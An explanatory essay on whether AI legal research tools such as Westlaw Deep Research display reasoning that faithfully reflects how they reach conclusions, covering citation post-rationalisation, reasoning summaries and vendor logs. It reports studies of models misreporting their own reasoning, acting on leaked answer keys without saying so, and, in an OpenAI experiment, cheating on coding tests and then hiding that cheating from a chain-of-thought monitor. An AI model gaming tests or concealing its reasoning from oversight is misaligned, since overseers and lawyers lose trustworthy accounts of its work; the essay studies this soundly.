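# Transparency of AI legal research: whether the displayed reasoning shows how the conclusion was reached

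## What a legal research report shows and what a faithful explanation is

AI legal research tools take a question in ordinary language, search a collection of statutes, court decisions and commentary, and return a written answer with citations. The newer tools also display a research plan, the search steps and the reasons for the conclusion. Their makers say this display lets lawyers see how the tool reached its result.

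Suppose clause 14 of a bakery's lease lets it leave if the landlord fails to repair a serious defect within thirty days of "notice in writing". The bakery reports a broken ventilation system by email, and the landlord doesn't repair it within thirty days. The bakery's lawyer asks a research tool whether the email counted as notice. The tool's report opens with a plan to find the legal definition of "writing", find decisions on email notice under commercial leases, and check the lease for rules on how to send notices. It then lists the steps, each with its searches and sources, followed by the analysis. According to the analysis, a statute gives electronic records the same force as paper, an appeal court has applied that statute to a lease, and nothing in clause 14 excludes email. The report's conclusion is that the notice was valid. Every legal authority (a statute, precedent or contract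 clause cited as support) has a link.

Much of this shape comes from the software's design. *LawCompass* (2026), which describes a legal research system with several cooperating agents, sets out a fixed template for the report: issues, detailed analysis, statutory provisions, case references, risk alerts and a disclaimer. The headings would be the same however the search went. Some makers claim that the display also shows how the system reached its conclusions. In *What true deep research looks like*, Thomson Reuters, which publishes the Westlaw legal database, describes a research log that documents "how conclusions were formed".

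### How the tool produces its text

Such a tool runs on a language model, a program that generates text. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run the network on very large amounts of data, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The developers therefore do not write the rules the model works by. The finished model writes roughly one word at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that each word takes billions of computations and that the strategies in them arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

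A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres typically writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. Writing the steps often improves the answer, since each written word becomes input for the words that follow. Developers now build "reasoning systems" that routinely write such steps.

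Without retrieval, a language model answers from what it learned in training. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to a closed-book setting. If a lawyer asks what year a court decided an obscure case, the model may give a realistic-looking year that is wrong. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component first picks documents from a legal database, and the software passes their text to the model with the question. The model can draw on that text but doesn't have to. Magesh and colleagues warn that when a special rule displaces a general one, the model may follow the general rule instead of the retrieved document, because it may have trained on far more text about the general rule.

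A research agent runs many such searches and decides what to look for next. In *LawCompass*, a planner turns the lawyer's question into a list of tasks, an executor searches on each task and summarises the evidence, and a synthesis agent writes the report. If the plan does not fit the required format, a repair module fills in missing information, removes invalid tasks and adjusts their number, so a formatting rule can partly determine the plan. Designs outside law are similar. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes them as increasingly converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

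### Four layers

The material behind the bakery's answer comes in four layers, from what the lawyer reads down to what the machine did:

1. The finished report, with its conclusion, its stated rationale (the reasons it gives) and its links.
2. The research log or reasoning summary. A log lists questions, sources and interim conclusions; a summary is a shortened account of the model's reasoning, often the work of a second model.
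3. The raw chain of thought, the full reasoning text as the model generated it. A system with several agents produces many of these.
4. The model's internal computation, which produced every word of the raw chain of thought.

Any two of them can differ. Reports depart from the research behind them when material passes from one agent to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can become less accurate along the way. In the bakery's case, one agent might note that the appeal court accepted email notice because the parties had always dealt by email, and the agent that writes the report might say only that the court accepted it. A summary can also leave out parts of the raw chain of thought. If the model spent half its reasoning on a decision against email notice and set it aside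 for a poor reason, a three-sentence summary may not mention that decision at all.

Differences between the raw chain of thought and the internal computation are harder to see, though a careful reader can sometimes catch them. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly writes 16 for the third side of the triangle, then uses 13 for that side when it adds up the perimeter and gets the right answer. The written steps would have given a different number, so some of the work happened outside the text. In other cases the text has no visible error. Researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 and found two computations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not what the model had done. Comparing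 the report with the log, or the log with the chain of thought, would not have exposed this, because all three can agree with one another and still differ from the computation.

### Correct, grounded, plausible, faithful

Magesh and colleagues illustrate their terms with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant, and here the correct answer is yes. It is grounded if it cites a source that supports it, such as *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that recognized the right. The same answer is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police interrogation, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. Their standard for grounding is stricter than the one computer scientists usually use, because the source must be law that governs the question. An answer that accurately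 reports an inapplicable decision from another jurisdiction is therefore still misgrounded.

A lawyer can check whether an answer is correct and grounded by reading the law, but this doesn't show how the model reached the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and wrongly takes it for the model's reasoning.

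Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If that is right, an experienced lawyer who finds a report's reasoning convincing has judged only its plausibility. An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

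Citations can fail in the same way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A model can also produce the answer from its weights and then attach a passage that fits, which they call post-rationalisation. The two citations look identical on the page. For the same-sex marriage question the possibilities are these:

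| | The cited source influenced the answer | The cited source did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source supports the answer | The model takes the answer from the retrieved text of *Obergefell* and cites *Obergefell*. | The model produces the answer from its training and attaches *Obergefell* afterwards. |
| The cited source does not support the answer | The model misreads a retrieved decision on another question, bases its answer on the misreading, and cites that decision. | The model takes the answer from *Obergefell* and cites *Miranda*. |

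A lawyer can tell the top row from the bottom row by following the link, but the linked source doesn't help distinguish the left column from the right. In the *Miranda* cell, the conclusion follows from real law despite the bad citation, so a lawyer who rejected it because of the citation would be rejecting a correct answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried to measure how often a model cites passages it did not use to produce its answer. They had a small open model answer questions from five retrieved passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim, and ran it again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the four words were added to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer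 but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14 and 15 per cent of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9 per cent on a third set, and 3 per cent on questions drawn from the wider web. Wallat and colleagues found a share of up to 57 per cent in an earlier version of the test, which used a much larger model and counted only the reruns in which the planted words reappeared.

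These experiments show that overlapping words can steer the choice of citation. They are weaker evidence about where the answer came from, because a model could use the Ledger article and then mislabel its source. The questions also tested general knowledge, and a model is more likely to have those answers in its weights than the answer to a question of landlord and tenant law.

### Four criteria for faithful reasoning

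Barez and colleagues treat a whole chain of reasoning as a faithful explanation if it identifies all the causally important factors behind the output and correctly describes how they combined. It may leave out details that didn't affect the output. They break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness, and the bakery's report can illustrate each.

Causal relevance concerns individual steps in the reasoning. Suppose someone edits the chain of thought so that the statute denies electronic records the legal force of paper ones, then lets the model continue. If it still concludes that the notice was valid, the step about the statute did not affect the conclusion.

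Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. Suppose the lawyer's question began "I act for the tenant". A colleague runs a counterfactual test by resubmitting it with "I act for the landlord" and changing nothing else. The tool cites the same statute and the same appeal decision, but this time concludes that the notice was invalid. Each report might pass as competent legal argument, but the conclusion depended on which client the lawyer named.

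An explanation is complete if it discloses every factor that was critical to the result. The statute and the appeal decision may have influenced the answer, along with a detail in the file, the landlord's reply to the email. If the conclusion would flip without that reply and the report never mentions it, a lawyer who uses the report to predict the tool's answer for another tenant, whose landlord didn't reply, will predict wrongly.

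Soundness means that the reasoning meets the standards of its field, in this case good law and valid inference. Suppose the model relied on a repealed version of the statute, and the report states exactly which version it used. The reasoning is unsound, but the report describes it faithfully. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but soon afterwards they call the criteria jointly necessary, which is not quite consistent. It seems better to keep soundness separate from faithfulness, because a faithful account of a mistake lets the lawyer see it.

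A judge's written reasons can justify a decision whether or not they describe how the judge reached it, and a lawyer might want only that kind of justification from an AI tool. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this objection. A model might copy the right diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explain it with textbook knowledge, and the doctor could still use the explanation to check the diagnosis. They answer that such explanations invite too much trust and can hide systematic errors that would be revealed only by knowing how the model actually reached its answer. Their answer is strongest for problems that the lawyer can't find by checking sources. The bakery's lawyer can read the statute, but it doesn't show that the tool would have given the landlord the opposite advice.

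The same researchers grant that written steps are more likely to matter on hard problems, where a model needs them to reach the answer, and that faithfulness therefore needs to be tested task by task. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so one can always find a counterexample under a strict standard, and it is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

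Even the degree of faithfulness is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, says that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. One proxy is to edit a written step, as in the example of the altered statute, and see whether the answer changes. A known weakness of this test is that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would have written, so the answer may change because the text is strange, whether or not the step mattered.

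## Westlaw Deep Research and its research log

Editing a model's written steps and running it again requires access to the model, but a lawyer who subscribes to a commercial tool sees only what the tool displays. Thomson Reuters launched Deep Research in August 2025 in its Westlaw Advantage and CoCounsel Legal products. Deep Research displays a plan, notes on the work in progress, a report with linked sources, and a research log.

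### From the question to the report

A lawyer types a question, selects a jurisdiction and picks a three-, seven- or ten-minute report, according to Thomson Reuters' *Run a Deep Research query*. AI agents then draw up a plan. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported at launch that users can review the plan before the agents carry it out. Dahn (2025) writes in *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever* that the agents use Westlaw's existing research tools. These include the Key Number System, which classifies points of law by topic, and KeyCite, which tracks whether a case or statute is still good law.

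While the agents work, the screen displays their steps, their status and "insights". In VentureBeat's *The anti-ChatGPT*, Dahn, who heads Westlaw's product management, says the agents follow references from one case to the next and update the plan as they go. The plan a lawyer read at the start may therefore differ from the one the agents carried out.

The ten-minute report adds arguments and rebuttals, cases on both sides, recent developments and related issues. For the bakery, it would include both decisions that accepted email as notice and decisions that rejected it. Citations appear as numbered brackets. Selecting one opens a box with a link to the full document, an AI-written summary of it, and the passage that supports the statement. The research steps appear at the bottom of the table of contents.

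Red and yellow KeyCite flags mark cases that later decisions have overruled or treated negatively, and Thomson Reuters states that the agents take these flags into account. Attorney-editors verify a case's direct history and add negative treatment by other courts, while a separate feature uses AI to flag points of law that may rest on an overruled decision. Most of the information in a flag therefore comes from human editors, not the model that wrote the report.

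The product has expanded since its launch. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced on 20 August that a rebuilt CoCounsel Legal was generally available in the United States, with research, drafting and verification in one place.

### What the company claims for the display

On a product page, Thomson Reuters describes the log as showing "how conclusions were formed" and promises a "detailed audit trail". The company's *What is Deep Research?* instead uses the phrase "what conclusions were reached", although in the same passage the company also promises users the "why" behind an answer. These wordings promise different things, because a list of interim conclusions only has to repeat what the tool wrote at each stage, while an account of how it formed them has to correctly identify what caused them.

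Company executives have since made broader claims. Ashraf and Colbert (2026), in *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes*, promise "full visibility into the steps taken" and write that lawyers can review every step in the reasoning process. Colbert (2026), in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, tells lawyers that they can "follow the reasoning as it develops". Thomson Reuters' official help page, *Use Deep Research*, is more modest. It promises "step-by-step research notes" and warns that the tool can be inaccurate, so nobody should advise a client or write a brief from its output without further research. None of these documents offers a test of whether the displayed reasoning matches the process that produced the answer.

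Three weeks before the launch, Frank Schilder of Thomson Reuters Labs, the company's research group, wrote in the Thomson Reuters post *What It Really Means for AI to Reason* (2025) that such models may reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, or the wrong answer by correct reasoning. He added that multi-step reasoning raises the risk of hallucinations that are hard to detect, particularly when the user can't see the reasoning. The post gives no figures for how often either problem occurs.

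Schilder's point about hidden reasoning is a good argument for displaying it. Suppose the bakery's tool writes, midway through its research, that the lease has no rules on how to send notices, when clause 22 requires delivery by hand. The lawyer can find the mistake by checking that step against the lease, but she would have no particular reason to look at clause 22 if she saw only the conclusion that the notice was valid. The display helps here only because the mistake appears in the reasoning the tool wrote out.

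The company's quality checks have the same limit. Ramanathan (2026), in *CoCounsel Legal*, writes that evaluators grade "the full chain of reasoning" as well as the final output, because an agent that gets the right answer through flawed reasoning won't do so consistently. Specialists also compare outputs with vetted answers to 150 to 200 standard questions. ZenML's *Agentic AI for Legal Research* (2025), a summary of an engineering article from Thomson Reuters Labs, describes evaluator models that apply the editors' criteria at scale and a good deal of manual review. These checks can find bad law and bad inferences, but they would not reveal that a sound reason had no effect on the answer.

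### An invented report, line by line

The report below is invented, including its statute and cases. It answers the bakery's question of whether an email to the landlord counted as "notice in writing" under clause 14.

| Line in the invented report | What kind of line it is |
|---|---|
| Searched appeal decisions for "notice in writing" near "email": 41 results. | Record of an event |
| Opened *Hale v. Orchard Estates* and *Dunmore v. Pike*. | Record of an event |
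| Electronic Records Act, section 7: "An electronic record has the same legal force as a paper record." | Source text |
| *Hale*: "The tenant's email was notice in writing." | Source text |
| *Dunmore* carries less weight because the lease in that case required registered post. | Statement written by the model |
| Nothing in the bakery's lease excludes email. | Statement written by the model |
| The bakery's notice was valid. | Statement written by the model |

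If the search software wrote the first line automatically, the line proves that the search took place, with those words and that number of results. The lawyer can run the search again and compare the results. A complete record also reveals gaps in the research. This one has no search for amendments to the Electronic Records Act, so the lawyer knows to check for them herself. If the log listed only selected searches, she couldn't tell whether that search had been run.

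The line about opening the two cases doesn't show how much of each judgment the model received. The software may have given it the full text, or only the paragraphs that matched the search. Thomson Reuters's citation ledger addresses this. Ramanathan writes that it tracks every source the agent brings into its context (the text the model has available as it writes) and "the specific passages it reads". Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer 'Fiduciary-Grade' Legal AI* (2026) quotes a stronger claim, that the agent "can only cite what it actually retrieved". Thomson Reuters told the site in April 2026 that the ledger was already available and that the company would develop it further.

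Colbert goes further still and writes that the ledger confirms that each source was "actually read and reviewed". A ledger can establish that a passage from *Hale* was in the model's input, which would meet the first of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation. But a log of the original run can't establish whether the passage affected the answer. To find that out, someone would have to run the question again without *Hale*.

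The quotations are the easiest lines to check, because the lawyer can follow the link and see whether the words are there. If they are, she still has to read the surrounding text, because the sentence from *Hale* might come from a dissent or from the judge's summary of the tenant's argument. *The Weekly Inference*, the law firm Steptoe's column on AI, likewise says that a link shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence or is still good law. Dahn told VentureBeat that a link in Deep Research can't lead to a made-up case, because Westlaw has none in its collection. He considers it a much bigger problem when a model takes the wrong information from a real document.

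The citation box shows a supporting passage from the judgment alongside an AI-written summary of the document. A lawyer in a hurry might check the report's account of *Hale* against only the summary, which would mean comparing one AI-written account of the case with another.

The sentence about *Dunmore* contains two claims. The first is that the lease in *Dunmore* required registered post, which the lawyer can confirm by reading the judgment. The second is that the tool gave the case less weight for that reason. That may be true, but the tool may instead have favoured *Hale* because it came first in the search results, or because the question began "I act for the tenant", and then produced a respectable ground for distinguishing *Dunmore*. The sentence would have the same wording and be equally sound in law whichever explanation was true.

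Event records can sometimes disprove a stated reason of this kind. If a complete log showed that the tool had never opened *Dunmore*, the explanation could not rest on a reading of the judgment, although the model might have seen a short note on the case in the search results. If timestamps showed that the software saved the model's comment on *Dunmore* before the model drafted its conclusion, the lawyer would know that the model did not write the comment afterwards, but she couldn't tell whether it had already settled on an answer without writing it down.

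The other two statements are about the lease and the law. The lawyer can check them by reading the lease and doing the legal analysis herself, which she would have to do anyway.

### How Thomson Reuters makes the log

The reliability of the event lines depends on how the tool records them. If software stores each search as it happens, a line such as "41 results" should be reliable. If a model writes the log from memory or from its own notes, it could leave out a search, merge two searches, or describe one that never happened. Thomson Reuters does not say in its help pages, product pages or connector guides which method it uses.

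The log probably combines records made by software with text written by the model. Software can easily record a list of sources, and the company's description of the citation ledger suggests that it does. But software cannot record why an agent preferred one case to another unless the agent writes down a reason. So if the log does explain how the tool formed its conclusions, the model almost certainly wrote that explanation, even if the software stores it automatically.

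A law firm has no obvious way to retrieve the underlying events. Thomson Reuters offers a connector that lets Anthropic's Claude run Deep Research within a conversation. The company's guide, *MCP Connector*, describes one tool that returns the current research plan and the percentage completed, and another that returns the finished report with its links and some citation metrics. It includes no tool for retrieving the searches or the list of opened documents. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector* describes a later version that sends every legal request through a single tool, Ask CoCounsel, with the stated purpose of keeping the orchestration on CoCounsel's side.

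The connector also illustrates how a model can end up writing the visible steps. alexchlou has published an adapted set of instructions, *Westlaw (connector optional; not enabled in v1) Deep Research*, for an assistant that uses the connector. Under these instructions, the assistant should list the plan and report progress "as if narrating the research process", without mentioning tool calls. A user who followed such updates would be reading one model's narration of another system's progress. Because the instructions are a third party's adaptation, they are weak evidence of what Thomson Reuters does in its own products.

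Lawyers also can't tell which model wrote a given line. Omar Bari, the technical architect of Deep Research, told VentureBeat that the team chooses between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depending on the task. According to ZenML, Claude 4 coordinated the tools at launch, while specialised agents handled cases, statutes and secondary sources. Thomson Reuters built the new CoCounsel Legal with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for developing agents, but Ashraf and Colbert call the architecture "model-agnostic". The company has also trained its own model, Thomson. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) says that the company is deploying Thomson first in a document-review feature and plans to extend it across its legal products.

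None of this amounts to a list of the models behind a Deep Research report, and Steptoe points out that the vendor chooses them. This makes the log harder to judge, because a researcher who measured the faithfulness of one version of Claude's reasoning could not assume that the result held for Deep Research. The company may also lack the full reasoning text to display, since some model makers release only a summary.

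### Deep Research Verify

Thomson Reuters added Deep Research Verify for US customers in February 2026. The company's *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) explains that the feature places statements from a report beside their sources and uses AI to assess how well they match. An "adversarial review" then looks for gaps and missing context. The company's *CoCounsel Legal — June 2026 Releases* (2026) reports that the UK version also flags possible misattributions and mischaracterisations. Thomson Reuters had brought Verify to Canada by September.

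If run on the invented report, Verify might warn that the sentence from *Hale* comes from a dissent, or find an important decision that the agents missed. Catching these mistakes would be valuable, since a busy lawyer could easily overlook them. They bear on whether the report is well grounded and the research thorough.

Verify looks for supporting passages after the report is written, so it does not show what led the model to its conclusion. It could find a passage that strongly supports a statement but that the model never used. It also relies on AI to judge whether the passage supports the statement, so its verdict is model-written too. The verdict is still more useful than most model-written statements, because the lawyer can read the passage on the screen and disagree.

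The company gives no error rate for Verify in these release notes. On the page that promises an audit trail, it complains that competitors with new AI-based rivals to KeyCite haven't published how they measure accuracy. A firm deciding how much checking to leave to Verify would want to know how its accuracy is measured and how often it passes a bad citation.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), which profiles Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer Joel Hron, lists as one requirement for CoCounsel Legal that the system validate its citations before it presents its findings. The lawyer may never see this earlier check. If the system dropped a citation at that stage, a record of the failed check could be informative. The bakery's lawyer, for instance, would like to know that the tool first relied on a third case and removed it because the case did not support the point. Thomson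 Reuters does not say in its descriptions of the log whether the log includes such failures.

### What LexisNexis displays

Lexis+ with Protégé, LexisNexis's main competing product, also starts with a plan. According to LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils Legal Intelligence Engine, Rebuilding Protégé Around Dynamic Agentic Orchestration* (2026), users can edit the plan before the system runs it, for example by correcting the jurisdiction or removing a data source. The system then shows its work at each step and the data it is using. Earlier versions followed a fixed script, but the new one can add tools, check its output and redo it. As with Deep Research, a lawyer who approved the plan still needs a record of what the system did afterwards.

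LexisNexis' *Legal AI for research and legal strategy* describes linked citations and a verification feature based on Shepard's, the company's counterpart to KeyCite, but it does not describe a research log. Users can compare AI responses side by side, which might expose an unstable conclusion. If two responses differed on whether the bakery's notice was valid, the lawyer would know to be careful, but not what had led to either conclusion.

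LexisNexis separates the parts of the display more clearly in its patent analytics product, PatentSight+. LexisNexis' *AI-driven patent analytics* describes a "reasoning summary" that updates as the analysis progresses, with separate sections for the plan, the actions and the methodology. Separating actions from explanations is sensible because readers can hold them to different standards. But a model could write the actions section too, so its heading doesn't guarantee that software recorded the actions.

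A small test by law librarians shows why a record of the actions is useful. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compared Protégé with Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, a separate tool from Deep Research. The librarians asked both for a fifty-state survey on "IIED", short for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a civil claim over outrageous conduct. For California, Protégé reported that it had identified no statutes or regulations, while the Westlaw tool noted that the statutes did not define the claim directly and listed some that might be relevant. For Minnesota, the Westlaw tool stated its assumption about what the user was looking for.

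An older Westlaw survey tool, which uses index tags instead of generative AI, returned results for all fifty states, though the library cautions that more results are not necessarily better. The librarians partly attribute the differences between the AI tools to the synonyms each tool generated for the legal phrase. These synonyms varied even from one state's entry to the next. A lawyer looking at Protégé's empty entry for California would learn more from the exact terms it searched for than from a well-written explanation of why no statute applied.

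## Reasoning summaries in place of the model's own reasoning

A legal research company that builds on another company's model can display only the text it receives from that company. Deep Research has used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three withhold the raw chain of thought of their current commercial models from developers. Developers can get a reasoning summary instead, usually only if they ask for it.

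### Anthropic's current rules

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, when a program sends a question to a Claude model, the response usually has one or more "thinking blocks" followed by the answer. The text in a thinking block is a summary written by a different model, "never the raw chain of thought". The model that did the reasoning doesn't receive the summary, so it can't correct one that leaves out something important.

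A display setting controls how much of the model's reasoning the developer can read. It can return a summary, only short progress notes (an option still in beta), or an empty block, which is the default on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and every model since Claude 5. No setting returns the raw text. The developer does receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back with the next request and the model can continue from where it left off. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning whether or not the developer sees a summary.

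Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may not work either, because six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, can refuse such a request. A vendor can still ask for the legal grounds for a conclusion, but the answer is then a justification written for the reader, separate from the reasoning that came before it.

The model writes the progress notes between searches, covering what it has just found and what it will do next, so they look useful for a research log. But Anthropic describes them as "written for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning", and the developer receives only a summary of each note. If the developer has turned summaries on, notes and reasoning summaries arrive in the same form, so the vendor's software can't tell them apart. The models also write fewer notes in long chains of searches, which are typical of legal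 research.

### From the full text to an empty block

Anthropic's first model with this kind of extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, displayed it in raw form. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, February 2025) gives three reasons: users could understand and check answers more easily, researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception, and the text was often fascinating to read. The first reason is close to Thomson Reuters's argument for its research log.

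The same post listed drawbacks. Some of the thoughts would be wrong or half-baked, and people might study them to find ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it did not know whether the text represented what was going on in the model, and that its results so far suggested models "very often" base decisions on factors they don't discuss. It called the display a research preview and promised to reconsider displaying the thoughts for later models.

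Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) said that a smaller model would summarise long reasoning. Only about 5 per cent of cases would need this, because the rest was short enough to display in full. Customers who wanted the raw text could ask the sales team. By August 2025, Anthropic's developer guide stated that Claude 4 models return a summary, with no exception for short reasoning. It still directed developers to the sales team in "rare cases", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning.

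According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company let developers leave out the summary as well in March 2026, so that answers would start to appear sooner. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the summary was omitted by default, and the notes stated that the raw chain of thought "is never returned".

### OpenAI and Google

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and withheld the raw reasoning. It still withholds the raw reasoning from developers, according to its current guide, *Reasoning models*. They receive a summary only if they opt in, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation.

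The guide's sample shows how easily a reader could mistake a summary for the reasoning itself. The question is about the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, describes the answer as a well-known fact and mentions possibly adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is famous. The answer is one plain sentence without that addition. Nothing in the summary's wording shows that it condenses another text.

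Google's guide to its Gemini models describes a similar arrangement, in which developers can turn on a summary of the reasoning and the software receives an encrypted version to pass back. Google tells developers that they can use the summaries to see how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". That claim is as broad as the one Thomson Reuters makes for its log, and it rests on a shortened version of the reasoning. A summary may also be missing, and Google tells developers in *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese-language guide, to write code that can handle thought blocks without one.

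With open-weight models, by contrast, the developer can read everything the model writes, because anyone can download the weights and run them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), written for the company's own open-weight models, tells developers to use the raw text for analysis and safety research but not to show it to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. It recommends showing them a summary instead. A lawyer using a product built on gpt-oss might therefore see no more than one using a product built on Claude, although the vendor could inspect the full text if something went wrong.

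### The reasons for withholding it

Anthropic's current guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summaries. This seems to refer to two risks named in its 2025 post, the risk to safeguards and the chance that the reasoning would contain dangerous material, for instance on weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic also has a commercial concern, since when a Claude model refuses to reproduce its reasoning, the company bases the refusal on contract terms that restrict reverse engineering and the duplication of model outputs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) was more direct, listing "competitive advantage" among the reasons for hiding the reasoning and acknowledging that hiding it had disadvantages.

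For a lawyer, readability is a better reason. OpenAI says the reasoning for a single response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), and a research run may involve dozens of responses. The bakery's lawyer, who chose a ten-minute report to save time, won't read all that, and much of it would be ideas the model tried and dropped. But the summarising model has to select what to include, and the lawyer can't check its selection.

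One argument concerns training. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a model programming tasks in which the code had to pass a set of tests, and used a second model to check its chain of thought for signs of cheating. The first model often wrote out its plan, in words such as "Let's hack". The researchers then lowered its reward whenever the second model detected a plan to cheat. The first model cheated less after that, but the second model missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the plans no longer appeared in the chain of thought.

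If customers could read the model's raw reasoning, a developer would have a motive to train it to look polite and sensible, and such training might teach the model to leave things out. OpenAI therefore suggests having a separate model write a presentable version, which removes that motive for training the raw reasoning. This is a transparency argument for summaries, since it aims to keep the raw reasoning informative.

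This doesn't settle the matter, because the experiment tested penalties during training, and a developer can display a text without penalising what it contains. Anthropic came close to doing this when it displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process, which had not gone through the company's usual character training. The argument also doesn't justify withholding the text from everyone outside the company. A law firm's technical expert could read the reasoning behind one disputed report, under a duty of confidence, and this would create little pressure to make all reasoning presentable.

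### What a legal vendor can record

These rules set an upper limit on what a vendor can put in its log. For a tool that runs on a current Claude model and searches the vendor's own database, the limit is roughly this:

| Part of one research step | What the vendor receives |
|---|---|
| The search that the model requests | The exact words, because the vendor's software runs the search |
| The documents that come back | The full text, because the vendor's software passes it to the model |
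| The raw chain of thought | An encrypted copy that the vendor cannot read |
| The length of the chain of thought | A count of tokens |
| The reasoning summary | Text by a second model, if the vendor turns it on |
| A progress note | A summary of the note, if the model writes one and the vendor turns the display on |
| The answer or draft | The full text |

The first two rows can support a very good record of events. Since October 2026, Anthropic has also offered a beta feature that lets developers trace requests and agent sessions in their own monitoring systems. The vendor therefore has no good reason to be vague about which searches the tool ran.

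The reasoning rows are harder to check because they show a summary instead of the model's own reasoning. Suppose the model wrote, in the raw chain of thought behind the invented report, that it needed a way to distinguish *Dunmore* because its user acted for the tenant. If the summary mentioned only the registered post, the vendor would have no readable text that contradicted it. If the bakery later complained about the advice, the vendor could produce the searches, documents and summary, but it would need Anthropic's help to recover the reasoning.

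The token count gives a slight indication of how much a summary leaves out. If the model spent 9,000 tokens on *Dunmore* and the summary is two sentences long, the vendor at least knows that a great deal is missing. The vendor could share the count with the lawyer, who would then have some idea how much was condensed.

A vendor has more freedom with a model it runs itself. Thomson Reuters could in principle record every word its own model, Thomson, writes. For outside models, a private agreement might give a vendor more than the public guides describe, as the sales route did in 2025, but Thomson Reuters hasn't said it has such an agreement.

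### What gets lost between reasoning and answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measures how much a reader misses without the full text, using 12 open-weight reasoning models whose reasoning and answers are both available. Young gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, and added six kinds of misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular answer, or an answer presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. Of about 35,000 responses, 10,506 gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words that would acknowledge the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

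The words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4 per cent of these cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, in neither text in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. When the two texts differed, the hint was almost always missing from the answer.

The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning varied widely between models. It was 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. The larger gpt-oss model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time, but in none of its 819 answers. Models often told the reader that they were following the professor, but much less often that they were following an earlier answer or a leaked key.

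Many of the omissions are less worrying than the total suggests, because the models with the highest rates usually answered with just a letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that A was correct, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, and answered "C". A one-letter answer leaves out every reason, good or bad, whereas a legal report has room to give them.

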